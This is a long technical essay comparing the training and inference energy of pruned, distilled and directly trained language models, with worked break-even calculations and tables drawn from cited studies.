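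Pruned reasoning models sometimes write much longer answers. When Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed one layer, chosen by similarity, from Qwen3 8B, the share of its answers stuck in repetition rose from 10% to 40%. With two layers removed, it reached 100%. Fine-tuning stopped nearly all the verbatim repetition but did not restore accuracy. Sparse pruning can cause the same problem. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with half its weights set to zero failed to finish 42.5% of its attempts at competition problems within 16,384 tokens. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens reduced this to 12.5% but hardly improved accuracy, so most of the extra electricity was wasted. Developers should measure energy per correct answer, using the answer lengths the pruned model actually produces.

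### Why sparse pruning often saves nothing

Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero rather than removing whole weight matrices, as depth pruning does, so it rarely speeds up training or inference on ordinary chips. These chips multiply matrices in blocks and can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If half the weights are zeroed at random, even a four-by-four block has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being all zeros.

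Software can store just the remaining weights, but it must also record their positions. When half the weights are removed, marking each position with one bit reduces storage from 16 bits to about 9 bits per original weight. In principle this cuts memory reading by 44%, but the chip has to unpack the weights before using them, which can cancel out the time saved. NVIDIA's two-in-four pattern avoids much of this work.

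Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, applied this scattered kind of pruning to nine image-recognition networks with 8 to 138 million parameters. They zeroed the smallest weights until accuracy dropped by more than 1%, which removed between 27% and 61% of the weights. They then retrained the networks, recorded the electricity used by the processors and memory, and multiplied it by an industry-average PUE of 1.58.

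Pruning did not significantly reduce energy use, and some pruned networks used more electricity than the originals. The pruned networks generally needed more passes through the training images, and each pass still involved full-sized tables of weights. The measurements cover only retraining, not running the finished networks, and none of the networks lost any layers. The study therefore gives no reason to doubt that a shallower language model uses less electricity per token.

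Mei and Stamp got much better results by storing each weight with fewer bits, which cut retraining energy by more than half in six of the nine networks.

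## Pruning a large model, distilling it, or training a small one

A developer who needs a small model can prune a large one, train a small one to imitate a large one (distillation), or train a small one directly on ordinary text. Pruning and distillation both require a large parent model. Whether they save energy depends mostly on how much of the parent's training energy the developer counts towards the small model.

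### Equal numbers of tokens

Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They pretrained a network of the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens, halved it using each of six pruning methods, one of which removed 16 of its 32 layers, and retrained each pruned network on 50 billion tokens. They also trained networks of the same pruned shapes from scratch (starting from random parameters), once on the 50 billion retraining tokens alone and once on all 250 billion. None of the runs used a teacher model.

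Two of the methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, are forms of sparse pruning. They set weights to zero either anywhere or in NVIDIA's pattern of two in every four. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and training speed on Google's TPU chips relative to the unpruned network.

| Method | What it removed | Scratch, 50 billion (%) | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion (%) | Scratch, 250 billion (%) | Speed |
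|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | 16 of 32 layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 1.9× |
| Minitron width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 1.4× |
| FLAP | Attention heads and channels | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 1.5× |
| Sheared LLaMA | Channels, chosen during training | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 1.4× |
| Wanda, two in four | Weights | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 1.0× |
| Wanda, anywhere | Weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 1.0× |
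| SparseGPT, two in four | Weights | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 1.0× |
| SparseGPT, anywhere | Weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 1.0× |

Every pruned network beat a network of the same shape trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. With 250 billion tokens, the 16-layer network trained from scratch overtook the depth-pruned one on all eight tests.

Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch can match pruning that removes whole structures but not pruning that removes individual weights, though the table contains exceptions. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA remove whole structures and still outperform training from scratch, while SparseGPT, which removes individual weights, does worse than training from scratch when it zeroes two of every four weights.

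Some of these leads are fragile. Nearly all of Sheared LLaMA's lead comes from OpenBookQA, which has the largest sampling error of the eight tests. Most of FLAP's comes from BoolQ, although FLAP also has clearly lower perplexity (7.97 against 8.82). Xu and colleagues trained on only one ordering of the text, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

### Equal amounts of compute

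Equal tokens hide a difference in compute. In the depth-pruning route, 200 billion tokens went through 32 layers, while the small network trained from scratch used only 16 layers throughout. The paper doesn't compare the total compute of the two routes, but the 6PD formula gives an estimate:

> pruning: 6 × 8.0 billion × 200 billion + 6 × 4.5 billion × 50 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs
>
> scratch: 6 × 4.5 billion × 250 billion ≈ 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs

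The pruning route therefore took 62% more compute and produced a less accurate network. With the running example's conversion, it used about 9,630 kWh, compared with 5,940 kWh for training from scratch.

The compute used for the pruning route could have trained the small network from scratch on about 405 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues also trained it on 500 billion tokens, and it scored 67.3%. With 405 billion, it would probably have scored between 66% and 67.3%, around two to three points above the depth-pruned network.

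The advantages of FLAP and Sheared LLaMA over training from scratch also shrink or disappear at equal compute. Networks with the same shapes, trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens, scored 66.9% and 67.0%, slightly above both pruned versions, though FLAP still had lower perplexity.

For sparse pruning, training on equal numbers of tokens takes roughly equal compute on ordinary chips, because they don't skip the zeros. Each route takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, so the comparison is fair, and three of the four sparse variants come out ahead. But the best sparse network scored 68.1% after another 50 billion tokens of training, while the unpruned parent scored 68.6% and runs just as fast on those chips. The developer would do better to keep the parent unless memory is limited or the hardware can skip the zeros.

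### How much training a parent replaces

Starting from a large model is much more useful to a developer who doesn't have to train that model first. A depth-pruned network scored 60.7% after retraining on 10 billion tokens, the same as a small network trained from scratch on 50 billion. The pruned network's advantage narrows as both networks train for longer.

| Retraining tokens | Pruned (%) | Scratch, same tokens (%) | Tokens scratch needs to match pruned | Pruned models needed to repay the parent |
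|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 60.7 | 49.8 | 50 billion | 9 |
| 50 billion | 64.4 | 60.7 | About 150 billion | 4 |
| 250 billion | 67.0 | 66.0 | About 425 billion | 2 or 3 |

The figures of 150 and 425 billion tokens are interpolations that assume accuracy rises by the same amount each time the number of training tokens doubles. The paper gives both 66.0% and 66.2% for the scratch run on 250 billion tokens. Training the parent took as much compute as training the small network on about 356 billion tokens. With 50 billion tokens of retraining, each pruned network saves about 100 billion tokens of training, so four such networks would together save more compute than training the parent took.

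Removing more layers shrinks the advantage. When both networks trained on 50 billion tokens, the depth-pruned one led by 3.7 points with 16 layers left, 1.2 with eight and 0.7 with four, and was slightly behind with two. Width-pruned networks kept a lead of five to eight points at every size, so the pattern is less general than the paper's abstract suggests.

Depth pruning also benefited surprisingly little from a better parent. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B, which had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75 times as many as their own parent. This parent raised the depth-pruned network's score by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, depending on how long they retrained it. (One of Meta's averages is misprinted as 63.4%; its eight test scores average 64.8%.) The width-pruned network gained about four points after 50 billion tokens of retraining. Removing layers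 apparently discarded much of what the longer training had added.

### Minitron and the cost of a model family

The usual argument that pruning saves training energy is about families of models. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) introduced NVIDIA's Minitron models, which they made by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model to about 8 and 4 billion parameters and retraining each version on 94 billion tokens. NVIDIA had trained an earlier 8-billion-parameter model on 3.8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many.

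The pruned 8-billion-parameter model also scored higher on MMLU (63.8% against 54.7%). Part of that gain may come from the model it was pruned from, a later model trained on 8 trillion tokens.

To estimate the saving for the whole family, Muralidharan and colleagues assumed that all three sizes would otherwise train for the same number of steps. One step takes 4.4, 2.5 or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, depending on the size. In units of 10¹⁷ FLOPs per step:

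> three models from scratch: 4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 8.1
>
> one from scratch and two pruned: 4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40 = 4.49
>
> saving: 8.1 ÷ 4.49 = 1.8 times

The parent makes up 98% of the 4.49, so the result depends on whether anyone wanted the parent for its own sake.

| Models needed | All from scratch | With pruning | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8.1 | 4.49 | 1.8 times less compute |
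| The two small ones | 3.7 | 4.49 | 21% more |
| Only the 8-billion model | 2.5 | 4.46 | 1.8 times as much |
| Only the 4-billion model | 1.2 | 4.43 | 3.7 times as much |
| The two small ones, parent already trained | 3.7 | 0.09 | 40 times less |

The calculation also leaves out some of the compression work. During retraining, the 15-billion-parameter parent acted as a teacher, and its forward pass adds about 1.5 to each step. Muralidharan and colleagues also tried 15 candidate shapes for the 8-billion model and 18 for the 4-billion one, training each on 1.8 billion tokens. If those trials used the teacher too, the saving per extra model falls from 40-fold to about 20-fold for the larger model and 13-fold for the smaller. The saving for the whole family hardly changes, because training the parent takes most of the compute.

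Minitron is weak evidence for removing layers, since both of its pruned models kept all 32. When Muralidharan and colleagues compared methods after a short retraining, removing 16 layers gave a higher loss (2.155) than making the layers narrower (2.049), even though narrowing left fewer parameters. NVIDIA's later 16-layer Llama model lost about half of the original's score on word problems, and Shrestha and colleagues report that it kept only 34% of the original's score on a programming test.

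#### Several sizes from one training run

NVIDIA's more recent methods train several sizes together. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) started with a trained 12-billion-parameter model and ranked its layers, channels and heads by importance. Versions with 9 and 6 billion parameters use only the highest-ranked parts, so all three sizes share weights. Each training example goes through one of the sizes, with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. Developers can then extract either smaller model without retraining it.

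Producing the two small models took 110 billion tokens in total, which the paper says is 360 times fewer than training them from scratch, though its introduction also gives a figure of 40 times. The 360-fold figure implies that training from scratch would have taken about 40 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion for each model. It excludes the parent's training. If the parent also took 20 trillion tokens, the method reduces compute for the whole family by a factor of about 2.2.

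Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, extended the method to a mixture-of-experts model. They used 160 billion tokens to produce versions with 23 and 12 billion parameters from a parent with 30 billion. The paper repeats the 360-fold figure, even though the parent and token count differ from those in the earlier work. It describes a way to switch off layers, but the component that selects each model's shape chooses among widths, heads and experts, not depths.

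*Ministral 3* (2026) describes pruning Mistral Small 3.1, training the pruned model by distillation, then pruning that model to make the next smaller one. Mistral Small 3.1 remains the teacher throughout, and the whole process goes through the training text only once. The report calls this significantly more FLOP-efficient than training each small model from scratch, but the comparison again leaves out the compute used to train the parent.

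### What distillation costs

Distillation can use up to three kinds of compute. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add them together. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOPs per parameter for a forward pass, their formula becomes:

> compute ≈ 6 × student parameters × distillation tokens (student training)
>
> \+ 2 × teacher parameters × distillation tokens (teacher inference)
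>
> \+ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher's training tokens (teacher training)

Running the teacher during distillation increases compute over ordinary training on the same text by a fraction equal to teacher parameters ÷ (3 × student parameters). A teacher with twice the student's parameters adds two-thirds, and a teacher with ten times the student's parameters more than quadruples the total.

Busbridge and colleagues consider four ways of counting the teacher's compute. Suppose the 48-layer network in the running example has trained on 100 billion tokens and is then distilled into a new 24-layer network on another 100 billion.

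| What the developer counts | When this applies | Electricity (kWh) | Tokens for ordinary training with the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student training only | The teacher exists and its outputs are already stored | 640 | 100 billion |
| Student training and teacher inference | The teacher exists | 1,065 | 167 billion |
| Student and teacher training | Many students share the stored outputs | 1,915 | 300 billion |
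| All three | The teacher serves one student | 2,340 | 367 billion |

Storing the outputs saves energy only if several students train on the same text.

#### When distillation beats ordinary training

To find out when distillation is worthwhile, Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted an equation that predicts the student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it is trained on and the teacher's loss.

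Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training stayed below a limit, which was higher for larger students, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough text or compute, ordinary training always matched distillation, even when the teacher's training was not counted. When the teacher's training counted in full towards one student, ordinary training always gave the lower loss.

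Busbridge and colleagues say the last result should be expected. Ordinary training already minimises the student's loss on real text, so it would be odd if training a second model first and then imitating it reduced that loss faster with the same compute.

Beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student, apparently because the student could no longer learn to imitate it well. The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a smaller teacher trained for longer can work as well and take less compute to run. When the compute budget has to cover training the teacher, running it, and training the student, the best teacher size eventually settles slightly above the student's.

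These student models started from random parameters, so the results may not apply to pruned models. Muralidharan and colleagues tested pruned models when they made one with 4 billion parameters.

| Start and training method | Tokens | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters, ordinary training | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random parameters, ordinary training | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
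| Pruned, ordinary training | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned, distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned in two steps, distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

HellaSwag tests commonsense completions of short passages. On MMLU, only the distilled models did clearly better than guessing, which gives 25%.

The paper's per-step figures suggest that distilling on 100 billion tokens, with teacher inference included, takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary training on 150 billion. The paper nevertheless describes all the runs except the one on 400 billion tokens as using equal compute. Distillation still has an advantage, because the run on 400 billion tokens used 1.8 times as much compute as distillation and scored lower. None of these figures include the compute used to train the parent model.

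Distillation might also have improved the pruned networks in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and they list its absence as a limitation. The teacher's forward passes on 50 billion tokens would have added 59% to the compute for retraining but only 7% to the compute for the whole pruning route, so a developer who has already trained the parent has little reason to skip them.

### Training a large model in order to compress it

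Li, Wallace and colleagues argued in *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) that a large model is worth training even if the developer only wants a small one. They trained 3- to 24-layer versions of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. The larger networks took fewer steps to reach the same loss. Each step took longer, but the total time was still shorter, partly because small networks left some of the chip's capacity unused.

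Li and colleagues then trained every network for a million seconds and compressed it by setting individual weights to zero or storing weights with fewer bits. For most memory limits, a large network compressed heavily was more accurate than a small one compressed lightly. Deeper networks tolerated pruning better than wider ones. For most sizes, a network with 24 layers of width 768 did better than one with 12 layers of width 1,536.

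This is a stronger argument than a comparison that leaves out the parent network's training, because it counts that training in full. Equal time should also mean roughly equal electricity use, since power draw changes little with utilisation. The method saves energy by stopping the large network's training long before it has finished improving.

Li and colleagues measured the compressed networks by memory or the number of weights left, not by speed or electricity. Their sparse networks might save no energy when run on ordinary chips. Li and colleagues avoided distillation because it could take too much compute.

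The advantage also depended on having plenty of text. With 5% of the data, the largest networks no longer trained faster than smaller ones, and with 1% they overfitted and did worse. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that large models needed more text, which also weakens the case for stopping them early.

#### The case against training the large model

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already raised the main objection in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They pruned image-recognition networks with methods from earlier papers, then trained the same small designs from random parameters. They trained one version for as many passes through the images as the large network, and another for longer, using up to as much compute as the large network had.

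Pruning whole channels had little or no advantage over training the small network from scratch. For one pruned ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 72.6% after pruning and fine-tuning, 72.8% after training from scratch for the same number of passes, and 73.0% after training from scratch for longer. Liu and colleagues concluded that these methods were useful mainly for finding a good shape for the small network, not for the weights it inherited. However, when they pruned individual weights on ImageNet, training from scratch couldn't match the pruned network.

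The two papers are easier to reconcile because Li and colleagues pruned individual weights, the exception where Liu and colleagues also found that inherited weights could matter. Xu and colleagues removed half the layers of a modern language model, which neither paper tested.

Other researchers have disputed the result for channels. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) found that pruned image networks beat networks trained from scratch if the fine-tuning learning rate started high enough and fell on a suitable schedule. Tests in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also generally favoured fine-tuning, especially on ImageNet. A badly chosen learning rate is less likely to explain Xu and colleagues' results, because they tried five rates for every run.

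### Who pays for the parent

How to count the energy used to train the parent model depends on whether someone is making a decision or reporting a footprint. The decision-maker should count only the energy the decision can change. If a company has already released the parent, pruning it adds nothing to the electricity used to train it. If the developer would train the parent only to prune it, all of that electricity counts.

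A report has to divide a footprint that already exists. Attieh and colleagues assign each of K students 1/K of the parent's footprint, so the shares add up to the whole. But K can change if someone makes another student years later, and the rule assigns nothing to people who use the parent itself. If the parent is also a product, it should carry a share too, perhaps in proportion to the tokens each model produces.

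Training the 16-layer network that Xu and colleagues pruned took about 8,445 kWh, and retraining it after pruning took about 1,190 kWh.

| Share of the parent's training | Pruned network (kWh) | Compared with 5,940 kWh for training from scratch on 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the parent already exists | 1,190 | 80% less |
| One-quarter | 3,300 | 44% less |
| Half | 5,410 | 9% less |
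| All | 9,630 | 62% more |

The pruned network is also 1.8 points less accurate in every row, so the savings are somewhat overstated. Both totals should include experiments and failed runs, which could change the comparison if one route needs many more trials than the other.

If every company excludes the energy used to train its parent models, reports on small models will omit the largest training runs. That is acceptable only if the parent's developer reports those runs somewhere. Anyone who claims that a pruned model needed "40 times less training" should therefore name the parent, state who trained it and why, and give its training energy or at least its parameter count and number of training tokens.

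### Choosing a route

In the running example, suppose the 48-layer network is already in service and the developer wants a 24-layer version. Retraining the pruned network on 25 billion tokens, with the original as teacher, takes about 265 kWh. Training a new 24-layer network on 100 billion tokens takes 640 kWh. If the developer had to train the 48-layer network just to prune it, training and pruning it, then retraining the result, would use about 1,540 kWh, enough to train the 24-layer network directly on 240 billion tokens.

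A short trial can show whether the pruned network is good enough. It should include written answers and mathematics as well as the multiple-choice tests that most of these comparisons use.

| Situation | What to count | Route to try first | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable parent already exists | Pruning, retraining and teacher inference | Prune the parent and retrain with distillation | If only a few layers would remain, or the pruned model fails at the intended task, train a small model directly |
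| Several small models are needed | The parent's training once, plus compression for each model | Train one parent and derive the others from it | If nobody needs the parent itself and there are only two or three small models, compare the totals first |
| One small model is needed and no parent exists | All of the parent's training | Train the small model directly | If the parent will have other uses, count only the small model's share |

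## Calculating when savings in use repay the training cost

The totals for pruning, distilling and direct training cover only the energy used before the model goes into service. Processing each token after that also uses electricity, and enough use can change which method takes the least energy overall.

Training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and inference takes 2. Suppose a network with P parameters trains on D tokens and later serves T tokens, counting both the tokens it reads and those it writes:

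> training: 6 × P × D
>
> inference: 2 × P × T
>
> equal when T = 3 × D

P appears on both sides and cancels, so depth doesn't affect this result. Both networks in the running example trained on 100 billion tokens, so each has used as much energy in service as in training once it has served 300 billion. By then the 48-layer network has used 1,275 kWh in training and another 1,275 kWh in service. Serving a billion tokens takes 4.25 kWh with the 48-layer network and about 2.1 kWh with the 24-layer network.

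Including experiments raises the threshold from 300 billion inference tokens to about 960 billion, using the multiplier of 3.2 from Olmo 3's pretraining.

Emissions can break even at a different time from energy. If the developer trains the network in France, where electricity emits 0.022 kg per kWh, and serves it from Austin, where it emits 0.332 kg per kWh, emissions from inference match those from training after only 20 billion tokens.

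### Why writing text breaks the rule

The threshold of 3D assumes that a FLOP takes the same energy in use as in training. This is roughly true when a model processes a prompt, because the chip handles all the prompt's tokens together. It is not true when the model generates one token at a time, because the chip then spends most of its time loading weights from memory. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) puts utilisation at 40–60% in training but as low as about 1% in generation.

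Let k be the energy per FLOP in service divided by the energy per FLOP in training. The threshold becomes:

> T = 3 × D ÷ k

Sardana and colleagues use an average request in which the model reads 70 tokens and writes 215. If chips run at 50% utilisation for training and reading and 1% for writing, and draw the same power throughout, k is (70 × 1 + 215 × 50) ÷ 285, or about 38. This lowers the threshold for the running example from 300 billion tokens to about 8 billion.

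A busy service would have a much lower k, since handling many requests at once can cut energy per token by a factor of more than 40. Storing the weights in fewer bits lowers k further. A break-even estimate therefore needs a measured energy per token, or at least a range for k.

### Three comparisons for a pruned network

#### Against its unpruned parent

Here only the retraining has to be repaid. With R tokens of retraining:

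> retraining: 6 × pruned parameters × R
>
> saving in use: 2 × (parent parameters − pruned parameters) × T
>
> break-even: T = 3 × R × pruned parameters ÷ (parent parameters − pruned parameters)

Removing half the layers makes the last fraction equal to 1, so the savings offset the retraining after the network has served 3R tokens. Removing a quarter of them raises the break-even point to 9R, because the remaining network is larger, which makes it take more computation to retrain and save less per token. If the parent acts as a teacher during retraining, its forward passes raise the break-even point for removing half the layers from 3R to 5R.

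In the running example, retraining the 24-layer network on 25 billion tokens with the parent as teacher takes about 265 kWh. By the formula, the savings in use equal that energy after 125 billion tokens. The table shows how much this number changes with k and when electricity use falls by less than FLOPs.

| Energy per FLOP in service | Pruning saves 50% per token | Pruning saves 30% per token |
|---|---|---|
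| Same as in training | 125 billion tokens | 208 billion tokens |
| 38 times as much | 3.3 billion tokens | 5.5 billion tokens |

At 285 tokens per request, this range is about 12 million to 730 million requests. A public chatbot could pass the upper figure quickly, while an internal tool at a small company might never reach the lower one. All four figures hold only if the pruned network's answers are no longer than its parent's.

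#### Against a shallow network trained from scratch

The pruned network has the same shape as a 24-layer network trained directly, so the two use the same energy per token. Training the 48-layer network, pruning it and retraining it takes about 1,540 kWh, compared with 640 kWh for training the 24-layer network on 100 billion tokens. Using the model more spreads the extra 900 kWh over more tokens but never recovers it.

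The extra energy is therefore justified only if the pruned network has better quality. Better quality can save some energy if users repeat a request until the answer is right. Suppose the pruned network answers correctly 63% of the time and the directly trained one 60%. The pruned network then needs about 5% fewer tokens for the same number of correct answers, which would offset the 900 kWh after roughly 9 trillion tokens at k = 1. But the developer could also have used those 900 kWh to train the shallow network on more text, and in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a 16-layer network trained that way beat the depth-pruned one.

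If the parent already exists, the result reverses, and the pruned network is ahead before it has served a single token.

#### Against a larger network of equal quality

Pruning advocates can make a better argument than this. If the pruned network performs as well as a larger network trained directly, it saves energy on every token, and those savings can eventually repay even the training of the parent:

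> T = 3 × (deep parameters × D + pruned parameters × R − larger parameters × D′) ÷ (larger parameters − pruned parameters)

D′ is the number of tokens used to train the larger network. With a teacher, the bracket also includes (deep parameters × R) / 3. The table applies the formula to the pruned 24-layer network, assuming k = 1 and 100 billion training tokens for every alternative.

| Layers in the equally good alternative | Energy to train it (kWh) | Extra energy for the pruned route (kWh) | Saving per billion tokens served (kWh) | Break-even point |
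|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 640 | 900 | 0 | Never |
| 30 | 795 | 745 | 0.5 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 36 | 955 | 585 | 1.1 | 550 billion tokens |
| 48 | 1,275 | 265 | 2.1 | 125 billion tokens |

With 48 layers, the alternative takes as much energy to train as the parent did, so the last row has the same result as the comparison with the parent. The first row is the comparison with a shallow network trained from scratch.

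The formula gives a break-even point only if the alternative is larger than the pruned network. The two must also perform equally well on the intended task, and the pruned network must stay in service long enough to reach that point. The calculation should also include experiments, because the deeper parent's trials use more energy. If experiments bring total training energy to 3.2 times that of the final run at every depth, the break-even point against the 36-layer network rises from 550 billion tokens to about 1.2 trillion.

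Equal quality is the hardest of these conditions to meet, given Xu and colleagues' result. A developer who can't demonstrate it should assume the first row applies.

### Measurements from the speaker networks

The FLOP formulas can be checked against electricity readings for the speaker-recognition ResNets. *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model* reports the energy each trained network used to process all of CommonBench, one of the test sets, in full (32-bit) and half (16-bit) precision. The last column is the training energy divided by the energy of one half-precision pass.

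| Layers | One pass, full precision (kWh) | One pass, half precision (kWh) | Passes that equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.94 | 1.53 | 41 |
| 34 | 2.67 | 1.94 | 24 |
| 50 | 3.11 | 2.30 | 22 |
| 101 | 5.03 | 3.13 | 43 |
| 200 | 8.51 | 5.45 | 41 |
| 419 | Did not fit in memory | 8.58 | 104 |

The 419-layer network needs nearly five times as many passes as the 50-layer one before its inference energy matches its training energy. If energy depended on FLOPs alone, the last column would be the same at every depth, because an extra layer adds arithmetic to training and inference in the same proportion. The 18-layer figure is suspect because that network's training energy is oddly high.

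These figures are the closest to a direct measurement of how depth affects inference energy, though they come from separately trained networks, not pruned ones. In half precision, going from 419 layers to 200 saves 36%, from 200 to 101 saves 43%, and from 101 to 50 saves 27%. Each step roughly halved the depth but cut electricity use by less than half, so the 30% column in the earlier table is probably safer for planning.

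Suppose someone pruned the 200-layer network to 101 layers, and it then used as little energy as the 101-layer network in the table. Each pass would save 2.3 kWh. If retraining took a tenth of the energy of training a 101-layer network, or about 13.5 kWh, six passes would save enough energy to offset it. But training the 200-layer network would still have used 87 kWh more than training a 101-layer network from the start, and pruning would not recover that difference.

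Lowering precision gave a better tradeoff between energy and error than reducing depth. Running the 200-layer network in half precision cut its energy by 36%, left its error almost unchanged (3.46% in both cases), and required no retraining. Switching to 101 layers in full precision cut energy by 41% but raised the error to 3.50%. A fair estimate of pruning's savings would therefore use a parent network that already runs in half precision, to avoid counting savings that were available without pruning.

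The readings also show that speed can be a poor guide to energy use. The 50-layer network took 3% longer in half precision but used 26% less electricity.

### Energy per query

Published figures for large commercial models are per query, not per token. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips that run the model used 0.14 Wh of this, ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion 0.02 Wh. If pruning halved the energy used by the AI chips and changed nothing else, the prompt would use about 30% less energy.

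The result depends heavily on what the measurement includes. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. The published emissions of 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent are market-based, and would be about 0.09 g using Google's location-based figure for 2024.

Independent modelling produces a similar estimate for short queries. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query for a leading model in a large, well-run deployment, with half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

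A break-even calculation depends on total energy, so it needs the mean energy per prompt, not the median. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for whichever model handles the middle prompt, so a small share of very long prompts barely affects the result. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for that reason, to represent typical use. But Oviedo and colleagues calculate that if 10% of queries involve long reasoning, total energy can more than double. In that case, a developer who multiplied the median by the number of queries would place the break-even point more than twice as far away as it really is.

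#### Chat sessions and agents

Agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little human input, use far more energy than chat. In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Its researchers measured more than 20 open models on known hardware and matched each closed model to the open ones with the closest observed performance. They estimate that, with the same model, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one uses more than 100 times as much. For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use by a factor of more than 30.

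These ratios can't simply be multiplied by Google's 0.24 Wh, because a session may contain many prompts. The Gemini estimates also start from Google's disclosure, so they don't check it independently. According to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, every model receives the same number of tokens, which leaves out differences in answer length. That would hide one of the main ways a pruned model can lose its saving, which is by giving longer answers.

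In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink in August 2026, Zeke Hausfather estimates the energy he used in eight weeks of heavy work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 1,138 prompts he typed set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used an estimated 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a plausible range of 60 to 290 Wh. His median session used about 0.6 kWh. Anthropic doesn't publish energy per token, so Hausfather converted exact token counts to energy using three outside methods.

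Agents also make "tokens served" harder to count. Hausfather's sessions processed 3.2 billion tokens, but 96% of these were earlier context that the model reread from stored results, which takes much less energy than processing new text. He assumes, based on Anthropic's prices, that a reread token takes a tenth as much energy as a new one. On that assumption, his 3.2 billion tokens are equivalent to about 0.44 billion new ones, and reaching the 125-billion-token break-even point would take about 290 such users over eight weeks, rather than the 39 suggested by counting every token equally.

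### How the sector divides its energy

Many papers, including the one by Belova and colleagues, state that inference now uses more energy than training. *Dissecting Transformers* (Jain, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) states that inference "dominates the AI energy footprint". Both papers present this as background without measuring it.

AI companies have not published the figures needed to calculate when savings in use repay the training cost. Google's study leaves out training. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complains that the major laboratories refuse to quantify their energy use fully, and that even the best disclosure so far, from the French company Mistral in July 2025, did not separate training from inference. According to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with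 another.

How soon inference uses as much energy as training depends on the number of queries and the energy each one uses. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh. At 0.31 Wh per query, inference would match that after roughly a trillion queries. A service answering a billion short queries a day would take about 2.7 years to reach that total. In its first year it would use about 113 GWh, a little over a third of the training energy. At 150 Wh per agent prompt, inference would match the training energy after about two billion prompts.

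These inputs come from different companies and models, so they give only a sense of scale. They suggest that short chat queries alone may not make inference the larger share, particularly if training includes experiments, which could multiply its total by about five. Long reasoning and agents could easily make inference larger. The split also depends partly on definitions, because text that a model generates during reinforcement learning counts as training here. Inference plausibly dominates for widely used products in 2026, but a developer would need an estimate of a particular model's use to know whether it does for that model.

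### Training a smaller network for longer

A developer who expects heavy use can avoid the parent altogether by training a smaller network on more text. Sardana and colleagues work out how far to go. They fix the loss that the finished model must reach, then look for the number of parameters and training tokens that minimise:

> 6 × P × D + 2 × P × T

When T is much smaller than D, the best network size and training length are close to those given by the usual training rule from Hoffmann and colleagues. As T grows, the best network gets smaller and its training longer. "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates that, for a model expected to serve 2 trillion tokens, replacing a 13-billion-parameter network with a 7-billion-parameter one trained for longer saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 17% of the total. The smaller network saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs in use, so the longer training must take about 0.7 ×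 10²² extra. The savings in use offset that extra after roughly 600 billion tokens.

FLOPs understate the benefit when the model mostly generates text. For a model with the quality of a standard 70-billion-parameter one and 2 trillion tokens of use, following the usual rule takes 1.3% more FLOPs than the best choice but costs 36% more money, because generating text uses the chip inefficiently. The extra energy would probably be between these two percentages, since an underused chip costs as much to rent but draws somewhat less power.

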